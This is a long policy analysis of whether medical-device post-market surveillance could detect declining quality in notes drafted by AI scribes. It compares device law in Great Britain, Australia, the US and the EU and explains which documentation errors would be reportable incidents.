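# Medical-device post-market surveillance as a model for monitoring AI documentation systems in health care

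## AI documentation systems, device surveillance and the argument for joining them

An AI scribe is software that records or receives a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a note, letter or summary of it. It is also called an ambient scribe, digital scribe or ambient voice technology. Post-market surveillance is the part of medical-device regulation that covers products already on sale. Manufacturers collect and review experience with these products, report serious incidents to a regulator and correct the faults they find. Post-market surveillance developed around physical products such as pacemakers and artificial hips, and it now covers many AI products too. It is less clear whether it could also detect a decline in the quality of AI-written notes, especially a silent decline, which produces no crash, alarm or visibly defective output.

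AI scribes have spread fast. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, gave one to more than 7,000 physicians at 17 medical centres, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. By August 2026 the National Health Service (NHS) in England was using 27 different products, none of which was legally a medical device, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Stanciuc was reporting on a finding by Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients, that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong.

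### From the consultation to the record

Dictation software types what a clinician says to it, whereas an AI scribe produces a note from a conversation between other people through several processing steps. These products have no settled classification, as Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) observed in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, but most share a basic design, which Kuhn (2026) describes stage by stage in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*.

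First, the microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the voices and noise in the room, and the device turns the sound into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. The recording misses anything that nobody says aloud, such as a rash the doctor sees, a gesture or an unspoken reason for ruling out a disease.

Speech-recognition software then converts the sound into a transcript. It calculates the most probable words from the sound and from patterns in earlier data, but more than one wording may be plausible when people mumble, interrupt or use specialist terms. Further processing groups the speech by speaker and labels each speaker as clinician, patient or someone else.

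The transcript then goes to a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. The model also receives instructions about the format of the note. It selects, condenses and rearranges material from the transcript, so the draft is new writing and may contain things nobody said.

Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so early mistakes can carry through to the note. In one test that Kuhn cites, of five products on 14 simulated consultations, about a fifth of the errors in the transcripts reached the notes. But later stages can also introduce errors, and a note can be wrong about who or what a sentence refers to even when every word is transcribed correctly. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Hyperscribe, a scribe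 made by the US records company Canvas Medical. A clinician found one section of a note nearly perfect, except that it recorded the psychiatric problems of the patient's father as the patient's own.

Finally, the clinician reads the draft, edits it and signs it, and is then responsible for its contents. This check is better suited to some errors than to others. A fabrication, something in the note that nobody said, appears in the text the clinician reads, but to notice an omission the clinician has to remember what is missing.

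Products differ from the basic design in ways that matter for oversight. Singapore General Hospital is both maker and user of its scribe, Note Buddy, which combines speech recognition with OpenAI's GPT-4o model and can handle consultations that mix languages, as *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes. Besides writing, Hyperscribe produces commands that the record system can carry out, such as adding a condition to the patient's problem list or creating a medication order. To do this, it works through the audio in short pieces during the visit, turns the transcript into a list of intended actions, and matches plain speech to standard codes for diagnoses, medicines and clinical findings. Each new piece of audio can change what the software wrote earlier in the visit.

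Once signed, the note passes to people who did not hear the conversation. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists referral letters, letters to patients, clinical codes, entries in the health record and suggested follow-up tasks among the possible outputs. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the UK device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), adds medication lists and discharge summaries. So a wrong dose in a discharge summary may reach a family doctor who has no reason to doubt it. Coders turn the same text into bills, and any software that searches the record can use the structured entries.

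Establishing later what the patient said depends on still having a recording. Retention practices vary, and NHS England advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps the audio, the transcript and the final outputs.

### Why regulators watch devices after sale

A trial before sale can miss a serious fault simply because it has too few patients. Suppose a device harms one patient in 10,000. A trial of 300 patients has a 97 per cent chance of including no cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of observing at least one, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 patients (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the frequency of the fault). A trial can also be too short, since two years of follow-up cannot reveal that an implant fails in its eighth year.

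Many devices reach the market with less evidence than that. Holtzman and Redberg (2025) note in *From Registry to Reality* that the US 510(k) route only requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already marketed. Even on the stricter route for high-risk devices, only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded, controlled trials. They argue that when evidence before sale is weak, the data manufacturers and regulators collect afterwards must make up for it. For AI devices, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, cite an estimate that about 43 per cent of those authorised in the United States lacked clinical validation data.

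Software devices also need monitoring because their accuracy can change after sale when the patients, the connected computer systems or clinical habits change. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) explain this problem, usually called performance drift, for the tools that radiologists use in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*. EU law requires manufacturers to "proactively collect and review experience gained from devices they place on the market".

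### Waiting for reports and going to look

The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) distinguishes passive from active surveillance by where the information comes from. In a passive system, the regulator depends on what manufacturers and health-care providers send in. European and British regulators call the reporting of serious incidents and corrective actions "vigilance".

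In the United States, the reports go to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" (hospitals and similar institutions) must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions, while individual clinicians and patients may report voluntarily. The agency receives more than two million reports a year, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*. It has long published them in a database called MAUDE. The FDA scheduled MAUDE's replacement for May 2026, with a single system that also covers drugs and vaccines.

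Passive reporting is valuable because a report can describe a fault nobody had thought to look for, but its weaknesses are well known. The GAO's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, records the FDA's view that reports are late, incomplete and too few. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also warns against using the reports to work out how often a problem occurs or whether it is becoming more common, because an unknown share of events goes unreported and the database does not show how often people used the device.

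Active surveillance means searching health records, insurance claims or patient registries for signs of trouble, whether or not anyone has complained. Kaiser Permanente, for instance, has used registries and records to identify devices that surgeons had to revise more often than expected. Because the search covers both patients who did well and those who did badly, it can show how often problems occur.

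This half, active surveillance, is much harder to build. Congress told the FDA in 2012 to extend active surveillance to devices, and the agency funded a coordinating centre, NESTcc, in 2016. A contractor to design the system was not chosen until November 2023, according to NESTcc's *Active Surveillance Update* (2024). Surveillance began in December 2024 with two products, a duodenoscope (a flexible viewing tube for the upper gut) and a robot-assisted device for removing gallbladders. Almost a year later, Holtzman and Redberg could find no published results. One persistent obstacle is that records and insurance claims often don't identify which device a patient received. Europe relies more on registries, whose quality is uneven. A review that Holtzman and Redberg discuss checked 46 heart and joint registries against a list of good practices. The typical heart registry reported on a third of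 the items and the typical joint registry on 60 per cent.

### Other clinical models and how to check them

Many clinical AI tools already come under device surveillance. Zhang and colleagues count 1,016 US authorisations by October 2024, most of them in radiology. Four kinds of tool are useful to compare with scribes, because each can be proved right or wrong in a different way.

| Tool | What it produces | How to check it |
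|---|---|---|
| Image reading | Marks suspected disease on a scan | A radiologist reads the same scan; a biopsy or later scan can settle doubtful cases |
| Retinopathy screening | Grades a photograph of the back of the eye | An eye specialist grades the same photograph |
| Sepsis prediction | Warns that a patient may develop a life-threatening response to infection | The record shows within days whether sepsis followed, though treatment after a correct warning may prevent it |
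| Cancer-risk prediction | Estimates a person's chance of developing cancer | Later diagnoses confirm or contradict the estimate, sometimes only after years |

For image-reading tools, Cuocolo and colleagues recommend that suppliers publish a baseline accuracy with its margin of uncertainty, so that a hospital can see when results fall below it. They add that where AI reconstructs the image itself, a hospital may have to keep versions made without AI for comparison. An AI scribe resembles these reconstruction tools, because the true standard for its note is the conversation, which is lost unless someone keeps a recording.

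### Six premises

Device surveillance is an attractive way to monitor AI scribes because it already has regulators, reporting forms and legal force, so a health service would not have to create them. But it can detect a decline in the quality of notes and get the problem corrected only if six conditions are met.

1. The tool falls under device law. The duties to watch, report and correct apply to medical devices, and a product's status depends largely on its intended purpose, the use that the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotion. A vendor outside the law may do the same things voluntarily, but a device regulator cannot make it do them.

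2. Its failures appear as identifiable events. An adverse-event report describes a particular occurrence, and the FDA's database has fields for the date, the device problem and the effect on the patient. If a scribe invents an allergy and a patient therefore goes without the right drug, the case fits the form. A small rise in omissions over thousands of notes has to surface as cases of this sort before anyone can report it.

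3. Someone notices the failures and reports them. Passive surveillance has no other source of information. A clinician must spot the error, put it down to the scribe and not to a slip of their own, think it worth reporting and know where to send the report. Losses at each step multiply: if clinicians noticed half of all serious errors and reported one in fifty of those, the regulator would hear of one in a hundred.

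4. Reports can be tied to a product and version, and compared with a denominator, meaning the number of times people used the product. Ten reports in spring and twenty in autumn look like a deterioration. If clinicians used the scribe for 100,000 consultations in spring and 400,000 in autumn, the rate of reports has halved. The version matters because one brand name can cover very different performance. When Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of Hyperscribe against scoring criteria that included ones written by clinicians, the median score stayed near 84 per cent for the first four and rose to about 95 per cent with the fifth, which used newer language models.

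5. The vendor can investigate and correct the fault. Detection alone protects no patient. In the case of the father's psychiatric history, Canvas Medical traced the error to vague instructions about speakers at one stage of its software. It rewrote them and changed its speech-recognition supplier, after which only two more complaints of the kind came in. The company was reporting on its own product, from 107 comments by early users, but the case shows what correction requires: records of what each stage produced, and control over the stage that went wrong.

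6. Hospital monitoring supplies what reports miss. This premise carries the active half of surveillance. Hospitals hold the notes, know how many consultations took place and can examine a sample about which nobody has complained. NHS England already asks organisations to monitor scribes themselves and to collect and analyse the data independently of the manufacturer. Without such checks, an error that escapes the signing clinician has no dependable route to anyone who could act on it. Monitoring cannot replace everything else, however. A hospital that finds its notes getting worse still needs to know which version it was using, and still needs a vendor able to repair it.

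## When an AI scribe is legally a medical device

The first of the six premises is that an AI scribe falls under device law. In most countries, whether it does depends on its intended purpose. The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 define a device as something intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease, or to serve a few similar aims. Regulators judge intended purpose by the manufacturer's statements, including those on its label, on its website and in sales presentations.

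Software does not become a medical device just because a hospital uses it. The MHRA gives the example of software that summarises a meeting between clinical experts. The summary may help them decide how to treat someone, but writing up a meeting is not in itself a medical purpose. The underlying technology does not determine whether software is a device either, so a scribe that uses a large language model starts from the same legal position as a dictation machine.

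Manufacturers therefore have considerable influence, but not complete control, over whether their products are legally medical devices. A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" is no defence if the advertising implies the opposite. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), applies the same rule and also rejects disclaimers that a product's features contradict. Both agencies also consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation.

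### The British guidance of July 2026

On 29 July 2026 the MHRA published guidance for Great Britain with nine worked examples. Five of them are not devices:

- a scribe that produces a transcript;
- a scribe that produces a summary;
- a tool that arranges information from the consultation as structured data, for a problem list, medication list or set of orders;
- a tool that suggests clinical codes;
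- a tool that drafts a discharge summary or letter, if necessary using the patient's existing record.

In all five, a clinician reviews the output, and the product adds no clinical inferences of its own. The coding tool may assign the code for a condition that someone names aloud, but it may not infer a diagnosis from hints. The structured-data tool may flag information that seems to be missing, as long as it does not derive new information that could influence a decision.

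The other four examples are devices. One is a scribe with an "insights" option that suggests diagnoses, follow-up or treatment. The MHRA treats it as a device even though the manufacturer describes it as a summarising tool and puts a warning on the screen. Another combines dictation with test results and proposes diagnoses while showing little or none of its reasoning. A third is an agent, meaning software that acts by itself. It saves the transcript without review, works out which tests the patient needs and orders them.

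The remaining device, Example 7, only summarises conversations. The MHRA describes it as identical in function to the scribe in Example 2, which is not a device. The only difference is that its manufacturer claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

This is a problem for surveillance. Suppose both products use the same language model, and an update makes both start leaving medicines out of their notes. The manufacturer that made the claim has a legal duty to watch for harm and report serious incidents. Its competitor has no such duty under device law, although its errors are just as frequent and as dangerous to patients. A vendor can also take its product out of device regulation by deleting the claim from its website, provided that the product really has no clinical functions. Stanciuc points out that this gives vendors an incentive to sell a scribe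 as a passive transcriber, because they avoid a process they would have to complete if they sold it as a clinical assistant.

Once a scribe is a medical device, its risk class determines who checks it. In Great Britain, devices in the lowest class, Class I, need no outside certificate. From Class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs one from an approved body, an organisation that assesses devices independently. Software belongs in Class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". The MHRA interprets this broadly, to include software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, and software claimed to support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. Under this interpretation, claiming that a scribe guides diagnosis could turn a tool that only summarises into a medical device and put it in Class IIa.

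### Did the British position change?

NHS England had earlier given hospitals different guidance. In April 2025 it said that simple transcription fell outside device law, but that products using generative AI to summarise "likely would qualify as a medical device" and would need registration with the MHRA, according to HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025). Suppliers were expected to hold Class I registration to appear on the NHS list of scribe suppliers, according to MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA ambient voice technology AVT AI scribe medical device qualification guide*, which cites the Royal College of Physicians' account.

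In July 2026 NHS England and the MHRA announced the new guidance in a joint letter to hospital leaders. The letter, NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), confirms that some products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft correspondence or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not devices. *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the supplier list now requires registration only "where applicable".

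The position changed for the most common kind of scribe, although the letter presents the guidance as greater clarity. The law stayed the same, since both answers are interpretations of the 2002 regulations. NHS England is not the device regulator, and its 2025 guidance said only that a summarising scribe was "likely" to be a device. But a hospital that followed that guidance would have expected the maker of such a scribe to carry a device manufacturer's duties, including vigilance, and in 2026 it could no longer expect this.

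The practical loss may be modest, because few vendors seem to have accepted the earlier reading. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of vendors' websites, procurement portals and regulatory databases in November 2025, found 118 scribes on the UK market. Vendors explicitly claimed Class I status for only nine of them. Those nine still make Stanciuc's description of NHS scribes as a group outside device law too sweeping, because legal status varies by product.

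Version 3 of NHS England's guidance still reflects the older view in one passage. It tells hospitals that maintaining a scribe's performance will require the manufacturer to act under "post-market surveillance requirements", but device law sets no such requirements for a scribe that is not a device. A hospital has to obtain the equivalent by contract. The joint letter advises boards to secure rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

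### Eight products out of twelve in Australia

The TGA draws nearly the same line as the MHRA, and several of its examples match the British ones almost word for word. It has also checked products on sale against that line. In July 2025, the TGA's *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software* set out the results of a wider review of software and AI. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* quotes one of the findings, that the agency needed to determine whether scribes were devices and, if so, whether they complied with the law.

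The TGA published the outcome in October 2026. It had sent a voluntary survey to the roughly 100 suppliers it had identified, 40 of which responded, and then examined the 12 most widely used products. Eight "included functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device", two needed more information and two were unlikely to be devices, according to Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026). The TGA observed that many of these products began as transcription and administration tools, and that some suppliers might never have considered the device rules.

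Yesil (2026) writes in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* that none of the suppliers had registered its product as a device. This is a short commentary on a doctor's own website, so it is weaker evidence than the counts the TGA published, but it fits what a TGA official said earlier in The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?*. The official said that many of the roughly 200 scribes then on the market were missing from the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods because their suppliers maintained that the products only transcribed or summarised.

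The review shows that vendors' descriptions of their products are a poor guide to legal status. Its figure of eight out of twelve is not an estimate for the whole market, because the most popular scribes may well have more features than the rest, and a supplier could dispute a finding of "likely". In Australia, at least, much of the gap in coverage comes from vendors who have not followed the existing rules, and enforcement could close that part without new law. *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a TGA official announced a move from discussion to compliance action and also criticised weak monitoring by vendors.

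Australia also has an intermediate status for some scribes that make recommendations. Such a scribe can stay off the register if its only purpose is to support a health professional's decision, it does not analyse information from another medical device, and it shows how it reached the recommendation. It is still legally a device, so the supplier must notify the TGA and meet the basic safety and performance requirements.

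### The United States

By contrast, the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lists several kinds of software function that are not devices, and three of them matter for scribes.

The first is administrative support for a health-care facility, such as billing, claims and scheduling. This covers a scribe's preparation of billing codes but hardly covers the clinical note.

The second is electronic patient records. Software that transfers, stores, converts or displays the equivalent of a paper chart falls outside device law on three conditions. Health professionals, or people they supervise, must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The software must be part of a certified health-records system. And its purpose must not include interpreting or analysing the records to diagnose or treat. Congress wrote this before language models could draft a consultation note, and it fits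 scribes imperfectly because they compose new text as well as convert formats. A vendor can argue more simply that writing up a visit was never a medical purpose. US vendors generally sell plain scribes without FDA authorisation.

The third function is decision support, on which the United States is more permissive than Britain. Under US rules, software can recommend a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional without being a device if it lets the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation, does not lead them to rely primarily on that recommendation, and does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments. Transcribing speech probably does not count as analysing such a signal, but checking a patient's voice for signs of depression might.

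In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. A scribe that adds "consider iron-deficiency anaemia" to a note, along with the blood results that prompted it, could therefore be a device in the UK but fall outside the FDA's active supervision in the US.

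Congress allowed the FDA to bring a record-keeping or decision-support function back under device law if the agency finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely, but only through a formal order after public consultation. The FDA can use this power once someone has demonstrated a danger, but the power doesn't provide a flow of reports that would help the agency discover one.

### How some scribes reach Class IIa in Europe

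EU law also begins with intended purpose. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on how to interpret the law, excludes software that only stores, archives, communicates or searches for data from being a medical device. A scribe that summarises does more than that, so the exclusion does not apply and the scribe's status depends on the purpose its manufacturer states.

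If the manufacturer gives an AI scribe a medical purpose, the EU's classification rule for software, Rule 11, applies. Software that provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" belongs at least in Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Little medical software stays in Class I. A vendor can therefore move its scribe into Class IIa by adding suggested diagnoses, or just by describing the note as information on which clinicians base treatment. A notified body, the EU's counterpart of a British approved body, then assesses the product against the vendor's stated purpose.

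Vendors that hold a Class IIa certificate have a commercial reason to say every scribe needs one, since certificates are expensive to obtain and competitors may lack them. Vendors without a certificate have a commercial reason to call their products administrative. A certificate shows that one product passed an assessment for its stated purpose, which does not establish that EU law requires the same of a competitor that claims less. This matters in the United Kingdom too, because EU device law applies in Northern Ireland and the MHRA's examples cover only Great Britain.

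| What the scribe does | Great Britain | Australia | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a visit for a clinician to review | Not a device, unless the vendor makes medical claims | Not a device, unless the vendor makes medical claims | Generally sold as a non-device | Depends on the stated purpose; some vendors certify |
| Suggests a diagnosis and shows its grounds | Device | Device, though it may be exempt from registration | May be outside device law | Device, Class IIa or higher |
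| Decides on tests and orders them itself | Device | Device | Very probably a device | Device |

### Updates, inferences and unread notes

Scribes change quickly, and a product can become a medical device after a hospital has bought it. The MHRA expects manufacturers to reconsider their legal position with every change. In Australia, a developer whose update adds a therapeutic function must stop supplying the product until it is on the register, remove the function, or qualify for the exemption. Even a small change can add such a function. In September 2026, the Australian vendor Heidi (2026) announced a version that acts on the administrative work around a visit instead of only documenting it. Booking a follow-up that the doctor asked for is administrative, but proposing one that nobody mentioned is a device function on the TGA's list.

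Care plans raise the same difficulty. Canberra Health Services has chosen a scribe called MedTalk AI, which drafts notes, referral letters and care plans for clinicians to approve. MacAndrew (2026) reports in *Canberra health service pilots Australian built AI scribe* that it "does not diagnose, triage or recommend treatment". Diagnosis, triage and treatment recommendations are much the same functions that would make it a device under the TGA's guidance. Nothing suggests that the description is wrong. But if the scribe adds a step that the clinician left out of a care plan, it is making a recommendation rather than recording the clinician's decisions, and a buyer can't tell from the product description whether it will do this.

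Even when an update turns a scribe into a device, post-market surveillance may not cover its notes. The TGA accepts that one scribe can contain both device and non-device functions. US law also bars the FDA from regulating the non-device part of a mixed product, though the agency may consider how that part affects the device part. A vendor could have to meet device requirements for the diagnoses its scribe suggests, but argue that those requirements don't cover omissions in the scribe's summaries.

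Inference is harder to classify. Suppose a patient says she has stopped "the water tablet", her record lists two diuretics, and the scribe writes that she has stopped furosemide, although nobody named that drug. In the MHRA's example, a coding tool may use only terms that people mention explicitly. This suggests that a product built to make such inferences would fall outside the example, though it would not necessarily be a device. The TGA goes further in its example of a letter-drafting tool, which must not select what is relevant from the patient's history. Read literally, that would exclude most summaries of a long record, because a summary has to leave things out. Elsewhere in the same guidance, the TGA is more lenient and treats selection as a device function only when the software uses it to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. On that reading, the furosemide sentence is a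 clerical error, although a doctor may rely on it when prescribing.

In the Medical Republic interview, the TGA official said that a scribe which records a diagnosis nobody mentioned "starts to be a medical device". The MHRA more carefully says that unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new intended purpose, although manufacturers should design against them. The TGA's written guidance is also based on purpose, so the official probably had deliberate features in mind. A scribe can therefore put an invented diagnosis into a patient's record and legally remain an administrative tool.

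The third hard case is a scribe that files its summaries without human review and does nothing else. The MHRA's stated reason for excluding summaries is that summarising is not a medical purpose, which is true with or without a reviewer. But all five of its non-device examples include review by a clinician, and its only example without review is the agent that also orders tests. A cautious vendor would therefore ask the regulator. This question does not arise when a clinician signs a note without reading it, because the product's intended purpose still includes a review.

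### Whether paperwork belongs outside

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. If software became a device just by producing a document that clinicians rely on, word processors and dictation software would qualify, and the regulator would spend its time on them. Compliance also costs money. In The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, one industry figure, who thought approval before sale was very important, said some small start-ups, including ones founded by doctors, do not have $100,000 to spend on meeting the requirements. And a plain scribe leaves clinical judgement to a clinician, who was in the room and can correct the draft.

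One argument against the MHRA's decision to leave administrative scribes outside device law is that the danger depends on what people do with the note. Stanciuc describes cases from Healthwatch England. In one, a scribe dropped the first word of a test result that read "null demyelination", and the patient was told of nerve damage of the kind that underlies multiple sclerosis. In another, a scribe recorded an instruction to continue taking Prozac that the doctor had never given. Both scribes were doing administrative work, but their errors looked like a diagnosis and a treatment decision. Unlike a suggested diagnosis, which is labelled as a suggestion, an error in a summary is presented as a record of what happened.

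If scribes remain excluded from device law, no one oversees the products, and the obligations fall almost entirely on health professionals and patients, according to the health-law researcher Megan Prictor. She compares this with Australia's other options, which include a lighter class of regulation. An Australian government briefing note, quoted in newsGP's *Little oversight officials air AI scribe worries*, likewise describes scribes as falling outside the framework with "little oversight".

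The number of notes a single fault can affect is a better reason for including scribes in surveillance than the severity of any single error. When a vendor changes its language model, the notes of thousands of clinicians can change on the same day, and each clinician sees only their own. Surveillance exists to find faults of this kind. A medical secretary who mistypes a letter can cause the same harm as a scribe, but the secretary's mistakes stay in one clinic. The argument from use ignores this difference, so it could also justify regulating the secretary's keyboard, which nobody proposes. In Great Britain and Australia, a vendor must currently report harm from a scribe's faults to the device regulator only if the scribe also does something clinical or the vendor has claimed that it does.

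## Which documentation errors would count as reportable events

The second premise is that if a scribe falls under device law, because of what it does or what its vendor claims, its failures are events that somebody must report. Device law has no category for wrong notes, so whether an error is reportable depends on general definitions that legislators wrote with mostly physical products in mind.

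### Who must report, to whom and by when

The American rules, Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), separate deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. A serious injury threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent such impairment or damage. European and British law use a single category, the serious incident.

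| Reporter | Event | Recipient | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed or the FDA has asked |
| US importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| US importer | Malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | Manufacturer | 30 days |
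| US user facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| US user facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer (FDA if the manufacturer is unknown) | 10 working days |
| US user facility | Malfunction | No duty to report | None |
| EU manufacturer | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days; less for the gravest cases |
| British manufacturer | Serious incident | MHRA | 15 days; 10 for a death or unanticipated serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |

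US reporting rules have two gaps that matter for AI scribes. A hospital that finds a dangerous error in a note before it injures anyone does not have to tell the manufacturer or the FDA. Many of the conversations that scribes record also take place in physicians' offices, which do not count as user facilities, even if they are group practices or part of a larger health organisation. These offices have no duty to report anything, including a death.

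Every time limit runs from the day the reporter becomes aware of the event. An American manufacturer is normally considered aware when any of its employees is, so a doctor's email to a scribe vendor's help desk would start the time limit, but a complaint in a feedback log that no employee has opened probably would not. A hospital is considered aware when its medical staff are, which by definition includes employees who handle medical complaints.

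In the European Union, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation generally gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident. The law firm Gleiss Lutz says the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would extend the limit to 30 days for serious incidents that do not involve a public health threat, a death or a serious deterioration in health. Both the Parliament and the Council must agree to the change, according to a European Parliament summary (2025). Britain's new surveillance rules, which took effect on 16 June 2025, cut the usual limit from 30 days to 15, according to BSI's *Great Britain's Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force*. The difference between 15 and 30 days is minor for scribes, because an error in a note may go unnoticed for months before any deadline begins.

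*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* count an incident as serious if it caused a death, a grave worsening of someone's health or a major threat to public health, even indirectly, or if it could have done so or still could. These rules require manufacturers to report such incidents but place no reporting duty on hospitals. The NHS's *Reporting safety issues about medical devices to the MHRA* nevertheless asks organisations that use devices to report events that injured nobody if a repeat could cause serious harm. When the MHRA passes such a report to a manufacturer that considers it minor, the manufacturer must explain why, and the MHRA can overrule the manufacturer.

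### Contributing to harm, and the clinician's signature

A note harms a patient only when somebody acts on it, or fails to act because of it. Device law covers such indirect harm. Under Part 803, a device has "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury if it was, or may have been, a factor, and the definition expressly includes user error. A report doesn't require proof, since a professional opinion can be enough to suggest a link. But no report is due if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a risk manager, would reasonably conclude from the available information that the device played no part.

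The MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements* likewise lists misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and inappropriate or absent treatment as forms of indirect harm. Indirect harm is the most likely result of an incident involving medical software, according to the AI Standards Hub's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents*, which summarises separate MHRA guidance.

For reporting purposes, an AI scribe's error still counts as a cause of an incident even if a clinician signed the note. If a doctor signs a note containing the wrong dose, the doctor's oversight is another cause. In Britain, a manufacturer must report a user's mistake if the device's design or instructions made safe use difficult. For a scribe, that could mean asking whether the screen let the doctor sign a long note without scrolling through it.

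British guidance also covers errors that the user catches. Under the MHRA's guidance for devices in general, manufacturers should report an incident that could have caused serious harm even if a check before use prevented the harm, and even if the instructions required that check. A vendor could object that reading a scribe's draft is a normal part of using it, not a check before use. The reasoning still applies, because the next clinician may miss the same error.

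Followed literally, however, this would make many corrected drafts reportable. A vendor that compared its drafts with the signed notes might find thousands of corrections to potentially serious errors, each with its own reporting deadline. A manufacturer can reduce this burden somewhat by agreeing with the MHRA to send periodic summaries of similar incidents once it has found the cause or taken corrective action.

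The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Complex and largely uncharted* concludes that, for now, the clinician or their employer would probably be liable for an AI scribe's mistake. The manufacturer still has a duty to report the mistake, but liability gives clinicians a reason not to report it, because they would have to admit signing the note that contained it.

### Malfunctions in software that is expected to make errors

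Part 803 defines a malfunction as the "failure of a device to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The specifications include every claim in the labelling. A pacemaker that stops has plainly malfunctioned, but an AI scribe's error is harder to classify because the manufacturer knows in advance that some notes will be wrong.

Every wrong note could count as a malfunction, since the scribe is supposed to record what people said. If a hospital produced 100,000 notes a year and one in 50 contained a serious error, that would be 2,000 malfunctions a year, and the manufacturer would have to assess each one it heard about.

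Alternatively, the specification could be a rate. If the labelling sets a limit of one serious error in 50 notes, all 2,000 errors fall within it. If the rate then worsens to one in 40, the hospital has 2,500 errors, but nobody can say which 500 are the extra ones. The scribe has malfunctioned, and only measuring the error rate across many notes can show it.

The wording of the American definition favours the note-by-note reading for fabrications, because no vendor intends its software to invent a prescription. Omissions are less clear. A summary has to leave things out, so whether an omission is a malfunction depends on how much the missing fact mattered. Labelling also matters, because a vendor that publishes no accuracy figure has no rate to fall short of, which gives vendors a reason not to publish one.

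American manufacturers cannot rely on this ambiguity once a patient has been seriously hurt, because they must report any death or serious injury to which the device may have contributed, whether or not it malfunctioned. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a section of the eCFR, the continuously updated online version of the regulations, still listed malfunction as a separate ground for a report in June 2026. British law is less straightforward, because a serious incident must first be an "incident". A harmful error within the expected rate would have to qualify as, for example, a malfunction, an inadequate design or inadequate instructions.

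The British definition suits scribes better in another respect, because an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance and the MHRA counts problems that manufacturers find in their own tests. If a vendor's testing showed that an update had doubled the number of medicines missing from notes, the finding could be reportable, provided the omissions might lead to serious harm. A decline can therefore sometimes be reported before individual cases surface, but only if someone measures it.

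British manufacturers must also report significant increases in the frequency or severity of incidents. This trend reporting addresses rates directly, but manufacturers have much discretion. They choose the statistical method in their surveillance plans, and must report an increase only if they think it could significantly affect the balance of the device's risks and benefits.

The 2024 Regulations also require manufacturers of in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests, to report a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the performance stated in the instructions. Regulators therefore already have a way to handle products that are expected to be wrong sometimes. They require a published error rate and treat a significant rise above it as a reportable event. A similar rule would suit AI scribes well, but this one does not cover them.

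### The Healthwatch cases

Healthwatch England began its research after patients told local Healthwatch organisations about errors in their records. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (16 July 2026) describes one clear clinical error. A patient who was also a healthcare professional found a misdiagnosis in an AI-written summary and pointed it out. Staff eventually corrected it and told the patient it was a typo.

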